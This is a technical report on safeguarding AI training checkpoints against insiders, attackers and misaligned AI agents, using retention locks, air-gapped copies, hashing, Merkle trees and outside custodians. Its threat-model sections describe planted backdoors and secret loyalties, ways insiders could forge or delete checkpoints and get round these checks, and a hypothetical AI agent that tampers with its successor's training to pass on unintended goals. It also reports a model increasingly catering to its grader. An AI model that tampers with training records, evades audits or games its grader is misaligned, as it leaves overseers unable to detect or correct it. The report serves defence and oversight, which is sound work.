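# Keeping AI training checkpoints safe from insiders with write-once and air-gapped storage

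## Training checkpoints, and who might want to alter or erase them

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's state partway through training. Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of processors, some of which fail along the way. Engineers save checkpoints so that they lose hours of work after a failure instead of the whole run. They delete most checkpoints once newer ones exist, to free up space.

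A developer may also want to keep some checkpoints for years as a record of how the model took shape. That record is of little use if the people it might embarrass can change it without being noticed, which is usually possible on ordinary storage.

### What a checkpoint holds

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with an input. The weights alone are enough to run the model. To continue training it, an engineer needs more, because the usual training algorithms carry a memory of recent steps. Adam, the most common family, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ (how the latest batch of data would push that weight) and one of its square:

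$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Each step then moves the weight roughly in proportion to $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. The running statistics $m_t$ and $v_t$ are the optimizer state. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that if a checkpoint omits them, training can resume with large spikes or noisy updates. It also reports that the optimizer file holds a second, higher-precision copy of the weights. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) finds that optimizer state makes up most of a checkpoint's size.

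A full checkpoint contains the weights and everything else needed to resume training. This report's running example is a training run of a model with 1 trillion parameters, from which the developer keeps 200 full checkpoints of 14 TB each, or 2.8 PB in total. An investigator needs only the weights to query the model as it was on a given day, but needs full checkpoints to attempt a replay, which means re-running training from one checkpoint to see whether it leads to the next.

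Some files that engineers call checkpoints are poor historical records. Engineers conventionally save the entire model and optimizer state each time, but *LayerCheck* (2026) proposes saving fast-changing layers more often than slow ones and, after a crash, assembling a checkpoint from layers saved at different moments. This is a sensible way to recover from a failure, but the assembled checkpoint is awkward to use as evidence because the model may never have been in that exact state.

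### Why an ordinary backup does not help

Backups guard against accidents, but the administrator who configured them can shorten their retention period or delete them. Software that mirrors one site to another also mirrors deletions. Alteration is harder to catch than deletion. If someone replaces checkpoint 120 with a doctored version, that night's backup copies the doctored version, and a few weeks later the last good copy expires on schedule.

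Criminals already use ransomware against backups and archives as well as live systems, according to Scality (2026), a storage vendor with an interest in the matter. Scality also says that AI developers tend to spread checkpoints over several tiers of storage.

### Reasons to keep checkpoints for years

If somebody tampered with a model during training, the evidence lies in its training history. They may have planted a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They may also have planted a secret loyalty, which leads the model to covertly advance the interests of some person or group while it otherwise behaves normally. Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Tests of the finished models mostly missed it, but a check of the training data turned up poisoned examples.

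Investigators can use a trusted earlier checkpoint to look for a backdoor's trigger in a later model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of the trusted checkpoint from those of the suspect model trained from it, then scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. Comparing these scores with those of a few clean models trained from the same checkpoint filters out changes that any further training would cause. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates without running the suspect model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested.

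The models were tiny by current standards, and attackers who know the method can defeat it, in one variant without weakening the backdoor. The method's reliance on an earlier checkpoint as a reference matters for an archive. If an insider who planted the backdoor can also replace that checkpoint with one that already contains it, comparing the two will reveal very little.

A long series of checkpoints also lets investigators narrow down when something went wrong. If they have a test for the unwanted behaviour, and the behaviour persists once it appears, they can test checkpoint 100 of 200, then 50 or 150 depending on the result, and so on. About eight tests will isolate the interval in which the behaviour appeared, and they can then review the data and code changes made in it. Either condition may not hold, and even if both do, a deleted stretch in the middle of the series spoils the search.

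Incidents also surface late. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began using goblins in their metaphors unusually often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit was subtle at first and became hard to miss only across model generations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the cause was a reward signal meant to flag good answers in one optional personality, which had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The habit was harmless, but a developer that discards a model's checkpoints when its successor ships would have none from the period when such a habit began.

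Saved checkpoints are also useful for research on training. OpenAI researchers, writing on the company's alignment blog, measured how far a model caters to whatever grades it. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain feature and an opposing authority prefers its opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The difference in how often the two copies produce the feature shows whether the model follows the grader or the other authority. Across several intermediate checkpoints from a training run of o3, the model increasingly followed the grader, a trend the researchers could not have measured from the final weights alone.

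Outsiders also have reason to want checkpoints preserved, because they must take a developer's word for how it trained a model, as the Future of Life Institute complains in a piece on verifiable training. A developer could give a false or partial account without anyone being able to tell. Outsiders could test that account against checkpoints saved during training and protected from later changes. Some developers have also made promises that depend on storage, such as Anthropic's promise in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of released models for at least the company's lifetime.

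Storing checkpoints also carries a risk, because each one is another thing to steal. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the American agencies NSA and CISA and their partners for organisations that run AI systems, recommends immutable backup storage, especially for logs. The same passage also recommends being able to delete models and cryptographic keys beyond recovery. A developer can do both only by deciding beforehand which files to preserve and which to keep deletable.

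### The people and systems to guard against

An insider is a person or an AI agent with legitimate access to the systems that make, move or store checkpoints. The retaining authority is the party that controls the archive and decides what to keep, how long to keep it, and who may read it. The retaining authority might also want to alter or erase checkpoints.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the fullest public account of who might tamper with a frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely, and add misaligned AI agents as a fourth group. The likely attackers of a checkpoint archive are slightly different, because someone who attacks the archive will often be trying to hide an attack on the model or prevent recovery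 from one.

Banerjee and Aarne give lower priority to crude changes to the weights, such as adding random noise, because developers routinely save checkpoints and record the model's error at each, so a sudden deterioration stands out. That holds only while the saved checkpoints and the error log are intact, which makes the archive itself a target. They worry more about a model swap, in which the attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned one trained separately. Their preferred defence is to sign checkpoints and check their fingerprints at every stage. In its policy proposals, Anthropic puts malicious modification of a model's weights in the same class of incident as theft of the weights.

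**A single engineer or researcher** who works on training has direct access to the pipeline, the data and the weights. Banerjee and Aarne observe that these employees' actions attract less notice inside the organisation than an executive's do. The insider may want to hide something they planted, or only an expensive mistake. Either way, the best time for them to alter or erase the checkpoint is before it reaches the archive.

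A **storage administrator** can delete checkpoints without knowing anything about machine learning. One change to an expiry rule can remove 2.8 PB, and it will look like housekeeping. The motive could be a grudge, a bribe, or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. *AI Integrity* predicts that insider and nation-state threats will overlap through such recruitment.

**An executive.** Banerjee and Aarne argue that senior leaders face weaker constraints than other insiders. They can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that would otherwise catch them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as precedents. None of these involved AI, so the argument rests on analogy and on how companies work, but it is still persuasive. A lock on an archive therefore gives no protection against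 a chief executive who can order someone to remove it.

**An outside attacker with stolen credentials** appears to the storage system as the engineer or administrator whose password he uses. *AI Integrity* opens with an invented case set in 2028, in which foreign operatives phish several engineers' credentials, study the company's data filters and slip poisoned data past them into a coding model. The company discovers the compromise nine months after the model is widely adopted. By then, an archive that kept checkpoints for only six months would have deleted those made before the poisoning. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, a page of retired security targets, also describes sophisticated intruders who might modify models after training to sabotage the company's work or use the models for their own purposes.

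Ordinary criminals also belong on the list of people who might want to alter or erase checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne leave them out on the ground that corrupting a model pays badly, but holding a checkpoint archive to ransom may pay much better.

**A misaligned AI agent** could alter or erase checkpoints, because developers now give AI agents the permissions of engineers to launch jobs, move files and clean up storage. *AI Integrity* considers an agent that has acquired goals its developers did not intend and interferes with the training of its successor to pass those goals on. Its two authors doubt that current models can do this but expect that to change soon. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running tasks failed during internal use in ways its existing evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access.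 That is far from tampering with checkpoints, but it is reason enough to trust an agent no more than a new employee, and perhaps less, since the threat of prosecution does not deter an agent.

If the archive sits in a commercial cloud, the storage provider's staff control the hardware and the software that enforces any lock. They can lose data, a court can order them to hand it over or destroy it, and the company can close the customer's account over an unpaid bill. Anyone who relies on the lock therefore has to trust the provider, though *AI Integrity* has no separate entry for it.

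### Five properties of a trustworthy archive

A good archive has to satisfy five conditions, and the adversaries above are not equally well placed to break each of them.

| Property | What it requires | How it could fail in the 200-checkpoint run | Who is best placed to cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Each file is bit for bit what entered the archive | A doctored file takes the place of checkpoint 120 | Storage administrator, storage provider |
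| Undeleted | Each file that entered is still there | A cleanup script removes checkpoints 90 to 110 | Administrator, holder of stolen credentials, AI agent, provider |
| Complete | Everything the rules said to keep went in | Checkpoint 121 never arrives, and later ones move up a number | Engineer, executive |
| Genuine when captured | The file is the real state of the run at the stated moment | The training system submits a clean checkpoint from a different run | Engineer, AI agent |
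| Still readable | Someone can decrypt, load and run it | Nobody can find the key, or the software that reads the format | Whoever holds the keys, or plain neglect |

Storage technology protects well against the first two but does little about the next two, because those failures happen before the storage system receives anything. If a checkpoint is forged before it is locked, the lock preserves the forgery. Similarly, locking data prevents only poisoning that would have happened after the lock. Vendors can be careless about this. Backblaze's *Your Training Data Is Your Most Valuable IP*, for example, claims that locking data prevents poisoning attacks.

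A tamper-evident record lets people detect a change, though it does not necessarily prevent one. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), summarising earlier work on audit logs, extends the idea to deletions and gaps, which covers the first three rows of the table. It also stresses that the record should be made at the time of the event, because one reconstructed afterwards is weaker evidence. For checkpoints, that means fingerprinting each one as the training system writes it.

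### The basic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. Anyone who has the original hash of a 14 TB checkpoint can hash the stored file years later and compare the two. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a model in training has no stable hash because its weights keep changing, but a saved checkpoint has one because it does not change.

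A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many files or blocks into a single top hash, the root, which changes if any of them changes, so one short string can cover all 200 checkpoints. But an insider who can replace a file can often replace the hash stored beside it. The remedy is a commitment, which is a hash given to someone outside the retaining authority's control so that nobody can later swap the file unnoticed. A custodian is a party that holds such a hash, a copy of the file, or a share of a key, and does not answer to the retaining authority.

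Write-once storage, or WORM ("write once, read many"), lets a system write a record once and then blocks any change or erasure, permanently or for a set time. Some products use a physical medium that can't be rewritten. Others block changes with software, so their protection depends on how well that software is controlled.

A retention lock is a storage-system rule that forbids anyone to change or delete a record until a stated date or event. A legal hold has no end date and lasts until an authorised person removes it. For both, it matters who can shorten or lift them.

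An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a stored copy and the systems an attacker could reach. A tape cartridge on a vault shelf is a simple example. An attacker could not reach it with a stolen password but could with the key to the vault.

### What developers have said in public

*AI Integrity* calls for immutable storage, such as WORM drives, for training data, along with approval by several people for any change, copies in separate places and periodic re-hashing. For the model itself, it recommends signed records of checkpoints and, ideally, a snapshot at every training step with gradients, random seeds and data batches. Banerjee and Aarne concede that this would create major storage bottlenecks and leave a scalable version to further research. Keeping selected checkpoints in write-once storage draws on both recommendations, but is an extension the report does not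 spell out.

A short search of public material in late 2026 found no AI developer that describes a write-once or offline archive for its training checkpoints. The search did not cover every developer's security pages, and companies have good reason not to disclose such archives, so some may well have one.

The closest example is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (19 October 2026 version), which aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, partly to make sure that insiders, attackers or AI models have not manipulated training. The redacted public text does not mention write-once storage of checkpoints. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, though these mostly left out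 physical security. A checkpoint vault requires much less than an air-gapped workplace, since nobody has to do their daily work inside it.

Anthropic also reports a working prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Google (2025) describes a software package for signing models and verifying the signatures, and plans to build tamper-proof metadata records on top of it. Both help show that the model in use is the one the developer approved, but they don't preserve the earlier checkpoints an investigator would need if the approved model turned out to be compromised.

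## Deciding which checkpoints to keep, and how much storage they need

Training software writes far more checkpoints than anyone would want to pay to store, so a developer building an archive has to choose which to keep for years, and how much of each. Those choices limit what an investigator can find out later, because nobody can recover what the developer left out once the run is over.

### What a full checkpoint must contain

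To replay the stretch from checkpoint 120 to checkpoint 121, an investigator needs everything that influenced the steps in between.

| Item | Question it helps to answer | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How did the model behave at that moment? | Everything that depends on running or inspecting the model |
| Master weights and optimizer state | Does training from here lead to the next checkpoint? | Replay, because training restarts without its memory of recent steps |
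| State of the random number generators | Did chance play out the same way? | A replay that matches wherever training uses random numbers |
| Batch order and position in the data | Which documents did the model see between checkpoints 120 and 121? | The means to narrow a search for poisoned data |
| The data, or references to it with hashes | What did those documents contain? | The poisoned text itself, if the source has since changed or vanished |
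| Code version | Did a bug or a deliberate code change cause this? | Any way to tell a sabotaged program from sabotaged data |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) | Did the run use the settings the developer reported? | A replay with the right step sizes |
| Logged error and test results | Does the stored model score what the log claims? | A quick check that file and log belong together |

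The weights and the optimizer state take up nearly all of a checkpoint's 14 TB. Most of the other items are small, and training software already saves several of them. *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, NVIDIA's manual for a training library, lists the contents of a complete checkpoint as folders for the model, the optimizer, the random number generators and the data loader, plus files for the configuration, the schedule and the losses. SNIA (2026), a storage-industry association, gives a similar but shorter list. Neither list includes the code or the training data, so the developer has to add those.

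If an engineer sets NVIDIA's library to save to object storage, the usual kind of bulk cloud storage, it sends the model and optimizer files there but leaves the random-number and data-loader files on the training machines. An archive that copied only the cloud folder would hold almost all of the bytes but could not be used to replay the training exactly.

The code is as important to keep as the data. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes a bug in training a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. The separate program that generated the answers computed one quantity from the weights when it first loaded them but did not recompute it when new weights arrived, which silently corrupted the answers. The saved weights alone would not have revealed the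 cause. An investigator would have needed that program's code, and also the answers and their scores, because in reinforcement learning much of the training data does not exist until the model writes it.

For the earlier stages, keeping the data itself takes less storage than one might expect. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a real model of about the running example's size, with 1.04 trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (word fragments). At 4 bytes per token, that is 62 TB, less than five full checkpoints. Storing the tokens in the order they were used in training also records the batch order. Privacy or copyright law may require a developer to delete some of the text, in which case the developer can keep only a hash and a reference for that text.

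The exact order of the training data is worth keeping because an attack can involve very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They estimate that those documents total about 287,000 tokens. Kimi K2 trained on 67 million tokens per step, so all 250 documents would make up less than half a percent of one batch.

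The archive should also store the files as the training system wrote them. During training, each processor saves its own piece of the model, called a shard, and engineers often merge the shards afterwards into a file for running the model. NVIDIA's merging tool may convert the numbers to a different precision. The merged file is fine for questioning the model, but it may no longer match the model's state during training.

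### How large one checkpoint is

Training usually computes with 2-byte weights, because they are fast, and keeps a 4-byte master copy, because many updates are too small to register in 2 bytes. Adam's two running averages traditionally add 4 bytes each:

$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{working weights}}+\underbrace{4}_{\text{master weights}}+\underbrace{4+4}_{m_t,\;v_t}=14\ \text{bytes per parameter}$$

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, gives the same total. For 1 trillion parameters, that is 14 TB, as in the running example, compared with 2 TB for the working weights alone.

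Some published rules of thumb are higher. Lockwood, in online notes on checkpoint storage, suggests 16 bytes per parameter. *FP8-LM* (2023) also gives 16 for conventional training, but that total includes 4 bytes for the gradient and leaves out the working copy. A checkpoint saved between steps can omit the gradient, since the optimizer has already used it.

Published checkpoint sizes mostly support 14 bytes per parameter. MLCommons, an industry group that runs a storage benchmark modelled on Meta's Llama 3, lists 105 GB for a checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model. That is 13 bytes per parameter, or 14 if the benchmark counts in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger. For its 1-trillion-parameter model, it lists 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. This is more than the expected 14 TB, probably because the model has more than 1 trillion parameters. The dimensions that OpenSFS (2026)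 lists for this model imply nearly 1.2 trillion, if its layers are built like Llama's. However, OpenSFS lists the checkpoint at 18 TB, and neither source explains the difference.

Many current runs need less storage. *Gefen* (2026) calls Adam and its close variant AdamW the de facto standard, typically with 4-byte averages, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes storing each average in 2 bytes with no observable loss of performance. Feng and Bertoncini also use 2-byte averages and report a full checkpoint of about 28 TB for Kimi K3. LMSYS (2026) gives that model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, so the checkpoint takes about 10 bytes per parameter.

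The choice of optimizer also affects how much storage a checkpoint needs. Muon keeps one running average where Adam keeps two, which halves the optimizer state (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). Muon is no longer unusual. Kimi K2's developers used a version of it, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another large model trained with it. The option in the table below that needs the least storage comes from *M+Adam* (2026), which lists a form of AdamW with no 4-byte values. This form rounds each updated weight up or down at random, so that small updates still have an effect on average.

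| Training set-up | Bytes per parameter | One checkpoint, 1 trillion parameters | 200 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 4-byte averages | 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 | 14 TB | 2.8 PB |
| Adam, 2-byte averages | 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 | 10 TB | 2.0 PB |
| Muon, one 4-byte average | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 10 TB | 2.0 PB |
| Adam, 1-byte averages | 2 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 8 TB | 1.6 PB |
| AdamW with random rounding, 2 bytes throughout | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 6 TB | 1.2 PB |
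| Working weights only | 2 | 2 TB | 0.4 PB |

The running example uses 14 bytes, which is the safe figure for planning. A developer whose optimizer uses fewer bytes can keep more checkpoints in the same space. But the developer should not round 4-byte values down to 2 bytes when archiving them, because a replay would then start from a state the run was never in. This problem doesn't arise if training itself used 2-byte averages, since those are the run's true state.

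### How often to keep one

Keeping a checkpoint from every step would give the most complete record. Kimi K2's main training took about 231,000 steps (15.5 trillion tokens at 67 million per step). At 14 TB per checkpoint, a run of that length would produce 3.2 million TB, more than 1,100 times the running example's archive. The per-step record that Banerjee and Aarne have in mind could be even larger, since it might hold the weights both before and after each update. If anything, they understate the problem when they warn of "major storage bottlenecks".

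Engineers save checkpoints to recover from crashes, and they save too many to archive them all. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 16,000 processors should save one every 9.3 minutes, or 155 a day, to lose no more than about 5% of the work between failures. At that rate, full checkpoints would fill a 200-checkpoint archive of 2.8 PB in about 31 hours. The Llama 3 run on which MLCommons based its estimate lasted 54 days, which would produce about 8,400 checkpoints, so the archive could hold one in 42. Some systems never write most of their checkpoints to disk. Han and colleagues propose a design that keeps frequent small updates in memory and sends only occasional full copies to permanent storage, so an archive would have to draw on the full copies.

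**Keeping checkpoints at fixed intervals** is the obvious way to thin them out. Two hundred evenly spaced checkpoints over 231,000 steps would be about 1,160 steps apart. An investigator who had traced a behaviour to one interval would have about 78 billion tokens of data left to search, which is one two-hundredth of the total, and investigators can search that much by machine.

Equal spacing suits pretraining, the long main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text, but it suits later stages badly. Near the end of pretraining, Kimi K2's developers trained it on 60 billion tokens of longer passages. This took about 900 steps, which could all fall between two evenly spaced checkpoints. Reinforcement learning can be shorter still. Feng and Bertoncini report that Kimi K3 took 50 steps, completed within a day, to match the performance that a smaller model had needed several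 days to reach.

These short stages are also where an insider has the best opportunity. Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning the data used after pretraining mostly requires inside access, that it may succeed more often, and that developers probably vet this data less carefully. The archive should therefore hold the checkpoint at every change of stage and several from within each later stage. When fine-tuning trains only a small add-on to a frozen model, the saved files are often only a few megabytes, according to NVIDIA, so there is no reason to discard any of them.

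For every released model, the archive should also hold both the full checkpoint it came from and the version that users queried, because developers often compress weights for release. At 4 bits per weight, the compressed version adds roughly 0.5 TB. Banerjee and Aarne also want automated tests run after pretraining, during the later stages and at points in between. If the developer publishes or relies on a test result, it should keep the tested checkpoint, because nobody can repeat the test without it.

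### Cheaper substitutes for a full copy

**Weights alone** take up a seventh of the space, so 2.8 PB would hold 1,400 sets instead of 200 full checkpoints. They are enough for studying the model but not for a replay, which is the main defence against a forged series because it can show that one checkpoint came from another by honest training. They work well as a supplement to full checkpoints. Adding one weights-only copy midway between each pair would take another 0.4 PB and let an investigator halve the suspect interval once more.

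**Compressed differences** record only what changed since the previous save. The published savings look very large, but most of these systems are designed for quick recovery from crashes. *LayerCheck* reports that saving only selected layers takes up to 22.6 times less storage than LowDiff, which saves differences. *BitSnap* (2025) reports shrinking the model's weights 16-fold and the optimizer state 2-fold. Because the optimizer state makes up most of a checkpoint, that would shrink a 14 TB checkpoint only to about 6 TB.

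Storing only the differences between checkpoints has two drawbacks for an archive. First, many of the methods discard information, either by keeping only the largest changes or by rounding all of them. That may not matter to an engineer who wants to resume training, but a replay that starts from approximate values will drift away from the original run, and nobody could tell whether a mismatch came from tampering or from compression. Second, as Han and colleagues explain, rebuilding a state means applying every difference in order since the last full copy. If an insider deletes one difference, every later state is lost up to the next full copy. Lossless differences would avoid the first problem but would probably save little storage here, because nearly every value in the optimizer changes over a thousand steps.

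**Hashes alone** take almost no room. At 32 bytes each, a common size, hashes for all 8,400 crash-recovery checkpoints would fit in less than 300 KB. A hash can't restore a deleted file or show how the model behaved, but it can identify a file that turns up later and, if exact replay is possible, confirm one. Banerjee and Aarne warn that training is not normally deterministic, so two honest runs from the same starting point can differ. The developer should still record hashes for the checkpoints it throws away, because a missing hash then leaves a visible gap.

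### Pruning, and who chooses what survives

Engineers can set ordinary training software to delete old checkpoints. NVIDIA's library keeps every checkpoint by default, but the configuration line `max_recent_checkpoints: 2` makes it keep only the two most recent, plus any older ones that have a named pointer. The library automatically maintains a pointer to the checkpoint with the lowest error on test data, so that one is kept too. This suits product development but serves investigators very poorly, because the checkpoint from just before something went wrong is usually neither one of the most recent nor the best-scoring.

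Pruning can also delete a checkpoint before the archive has finished copying it. If the software saves every 9.3 minutes and keeps two checkpoints, each lasts about 19 minutes. Feng and Bertoncini measured 5 to 6 GB per second when writing to shared storage, and at that speed 14 TB takes around 40 minutes to copy, so the software would delete the checkpoint halfway through. An engineer can prevent this by keeping each checkpoint longer, or by adding a pointer that protects it until the archive confirms it has a complete copy. Anyone with write access can remove that pointer, so it guards against accidents more than against insiders.

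Before training starts, the developer must decide which checkpoints to archive. Suppose the developer instead chooses which 200 checkpoints to keep at the end of the run, and an engineer has planted a backdoor shortly after checkpoint 120. Whoever makes the selection can drop checkpoints 118 to 125 and cite a mundane reason such as a shortage of space. Honest staff can do similar damage by keeping what seems interesting at the time. A rule based on step numbers and events leaves much less room for either problem, provided a custodian has a copy before the first training step.

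An insider who knows a fixed selection rule can plan around it. If the archive takes the checkpoint at step 120,000, the insider can arrange for the training system to submit a clean state at that step. Choosing some checkpoints at random makes this harder. The training system sends the custodian a hash of every checkpoint as it is saved, and the custodian requests a few randomly chosen files only after receiving their hashes. A forger would have to prepare a convincing fake for every save, because any of them might be requested.

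Rollbacks need their own rule, because engineers sometimes abandon a stretch of training that has gone badly, return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different data or settings. The run can then reach the same step, say step 120,000, twice. NVIDIA's library won't overwrite the existing checkpoint, so according to its manual the engineer must either remove the old folder or save to a new one. Removing the old folder would erase the abandoned branch, which may be the part of the run that most needs explaining.

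### A sample rule for the running example

Suppose the run has the same stages and step counts as Kimi K2's. The developer could then divide its 200 full checkpoints as follows.

| What the archive takes | Full checkpoints |
|---|---|
| The untrained model at step 0, and the last step of main pretraining | 2 |
| Every 2,000th step of main pretraining | 115 |
| Final pretraining at a reduced learning rate (about 6,000 steps): every 1,000 steps, and the last | 6 |
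| Training on longer passages (about 900 steps): every 300 steps, and the last | 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers): every tenth of its planned length | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning: every twentieth of its planned length | 20 |
| The checkpoint behind each released model | 10 reserved |
| Random picks by the custodian | 20 |
| For each rollback, the last save on the abandoned branch and the first on the new one | 14 reserved |
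| **Total** | **200 (2.8 PB)** |

Checkpoints are spaced more widely in main pretraining than an even split would give, which leaves more of them for the later stages. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. A developer that expects most of its trouble in reinforcement learning could reasonably double the number of checkpoints kept from that stage and take every 2,500th step of pretraining instead.

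Each checkpoint in the table includes everything a replay needs, and the archive accepts it only once the training software has marked the save as complete. The training data and the released files add less than 0.1 PB. The developer may add checkpoints to the list but not remove any. If releases or rollbacks exceed their reserve, the developer buys more storage. If they don't fill it, the custodian uses the remaining places to pick more checkpoints at random during the final stage.

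If a crash prevents a scheduled save, the archive takes the next complete checkpoint, and the log records the missed step and the reason. A custodian who knows only the rule and the length of each stage can then work out how many checkpoints should have arrived and ask about any that are missing.

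## Fingerprinting each checkpoint before it reaches the archive

Write-once storage preserves a forged checkpoint as faithfully as a real one. A developer must also trust the write-once appliance to work correctly, as Crosby and Wallach (2009) point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. The developer can reduce both problems by hashing each checkpoint as the training system saves it and sending the hash to a custodian.

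### The capture procedure

The order of the steps matters, because any delay before hashing gives an insider time to change the file.

1. Each training machine hashes its own part of the checkpoint while that part is still in memory.
2. A coordinating program combines these hashes into a Merkle tree and computes the root.
3. The program writes a short record containing the root, the checkpoint's number, the training step, the time and the hash of the previous checkpoint's record. It then signs the record.
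4. It sends the signed record to a custodian, who returns a receipt with the time of arrival.
5. The archive copies the checkpoint, reads its own copy back, recomputes the root and compares it with the one the custodian holds.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing AI models as early as possible because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. For a checkpoint, the gap is shorter but still long enough for tampering. Copying 14 TB takes around 40 minutes, and if the archive computed the first hash after copying, it would fingerprint the file with any changes already made.

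Hashing in memory is practical because the training machines share the work. In a run with 16,000 processors, eight to a machine, each of the 2,000 machines might hold 7 GB of the checkpoint. If each machine hashes its share on one processor core at 1 GB per second, they all finish in 7 seconds, whereas a single core would need nearly four hours to hash the whole file.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature shows which system made the record. The custodian's receipt shows when the record arrived, which the developer's own clock can't prove.

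In the last step, the archive should compute the root hash from the copy on its own disks or tapes instead of accepting a hash from the sender. Staff who do not administer the training system should then compare it with the original's root hash. If the two differ, the archive should keep the faulty copy and fetch another, because a transmission error and tampering look alike at first. The training software should delete the original only after the hashes match.

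When the training system reloads a saved checkpoint after a crash, it can run an extra check by comparing the file's hash with the recorded one. Google recommends a similar check, verifying a model's signature whenever another training run starts from it. If an insider sent the custodian the hash of a clean fake while the real run continued from a poisoned state, the reloaded file would not match its recorded hash. The check covers only the checkpoints that the system reloads, and an insider who controls the loading software can disable it.

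### A Merkle tree for a 14 TB checkpoint

Cutting 14 TB into blocks of 1 GB gives 14,000 blocks, seven from each machine. The hash of each block is a leaf of the tree, and each higher hash covers the two below it:

$$\text{leaf}_i = H(0 \,\|\, B_i), \qquad \text{parent} = H(1 \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $B_i$ is block $i$, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. The leading 0 or 1, which Crosby and Wallach also use, stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a block of data.

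Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, rounded up: 14,000, 7,000, 3,500, and so on. After 14 halvings, only the root is left. To prove that block 9,000 belongs to the checkpoint, the archive supplies the block and the neighbouring hash at each of the 14 levels. The checker hashes the block, combines the result with the first neighbour, combines that with the second, and continues to the top. If the final value equals the root the custodian holds, the block is genuine. With 32-byte hashes, the proof takes 14 × 32 = 448 bytes, and the checker does not need the other 13,999 blocks.

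The full list of leaves takes 448 KB per checkpoint, or about 90 MB for all 200, so the archive can easily keep every list. A custodian who stores only the roots needs 6.4 KB in total.

Suppose someone changes a single weight in block 9,000. The hash of that block changes, which changes the hash above it, and so on up to the root, as Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. Fifteen hashes change, and the other 28,000 or so stay the same. An investigator with the original tree can find the damage by starting at the root and following the hash that differs at each level. If a second copy of the checkpoint exists, the archive can make the repair by fetching only 1 GB from it.

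The number of mismatched blocks is also a clue to what happened. A single mismatch suggests a failing disk or a very targeted edit. If all 14,000 blocks mismatch, the file is probably a different checkpoint, or one that somebody tampered with by training it further, which changes nearly every weight.

### Linking each fingerprint to the one before

A root on its own carries no date. In 1991 two researchers at the telecoms laboratory Bellcore proposed a way to date digital files that works even if the dating service is dishonest. In Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), clients send the service a hash instead of the file, which keeps the contents private. The service answers request number $n$ with a signed certificate:

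$$C_n = (n,\; t_n,\; \mathit{id}_n,\; y_n,\; L_n), \qquad L_n = (t_{n-1},\; \mathit{id}_{n-1},\; y_{n-1},\; H(L_{n-1}))$$

The certificate contains the time $t_n$, the client's identity $\mathit{id}_n$, the client's hash $y_n$, and a link $L_n$ built from the previous request. The service cannot give a file a future date, because it would need hashes that other clients have not yet submitted. It cannot back-date a file, because other clients already hold the certificates that followed the earlier date, and those do not contain the new hash. The service also tells each client who came next, so a sceptic can check the chain from one client to the next. According to Haber and Stornetta, the only remaining fraud is to prepare a false chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

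A developer that runs its own chain could easily commit that fraud. To replace checkpoint 120, it would recompute records 120 to 200, which takes less than a second, and no other client would hold a certificate that contradicts them. The chain gives no protection against the retaining authority until someone outside holds a recent record. One such record is enough to prevent changes to all earlier ones. If the custodian's latest is record 150, the developer can no longer change the first 150 records but can still rewrite the rest, so the procedure sends out each record immediately.

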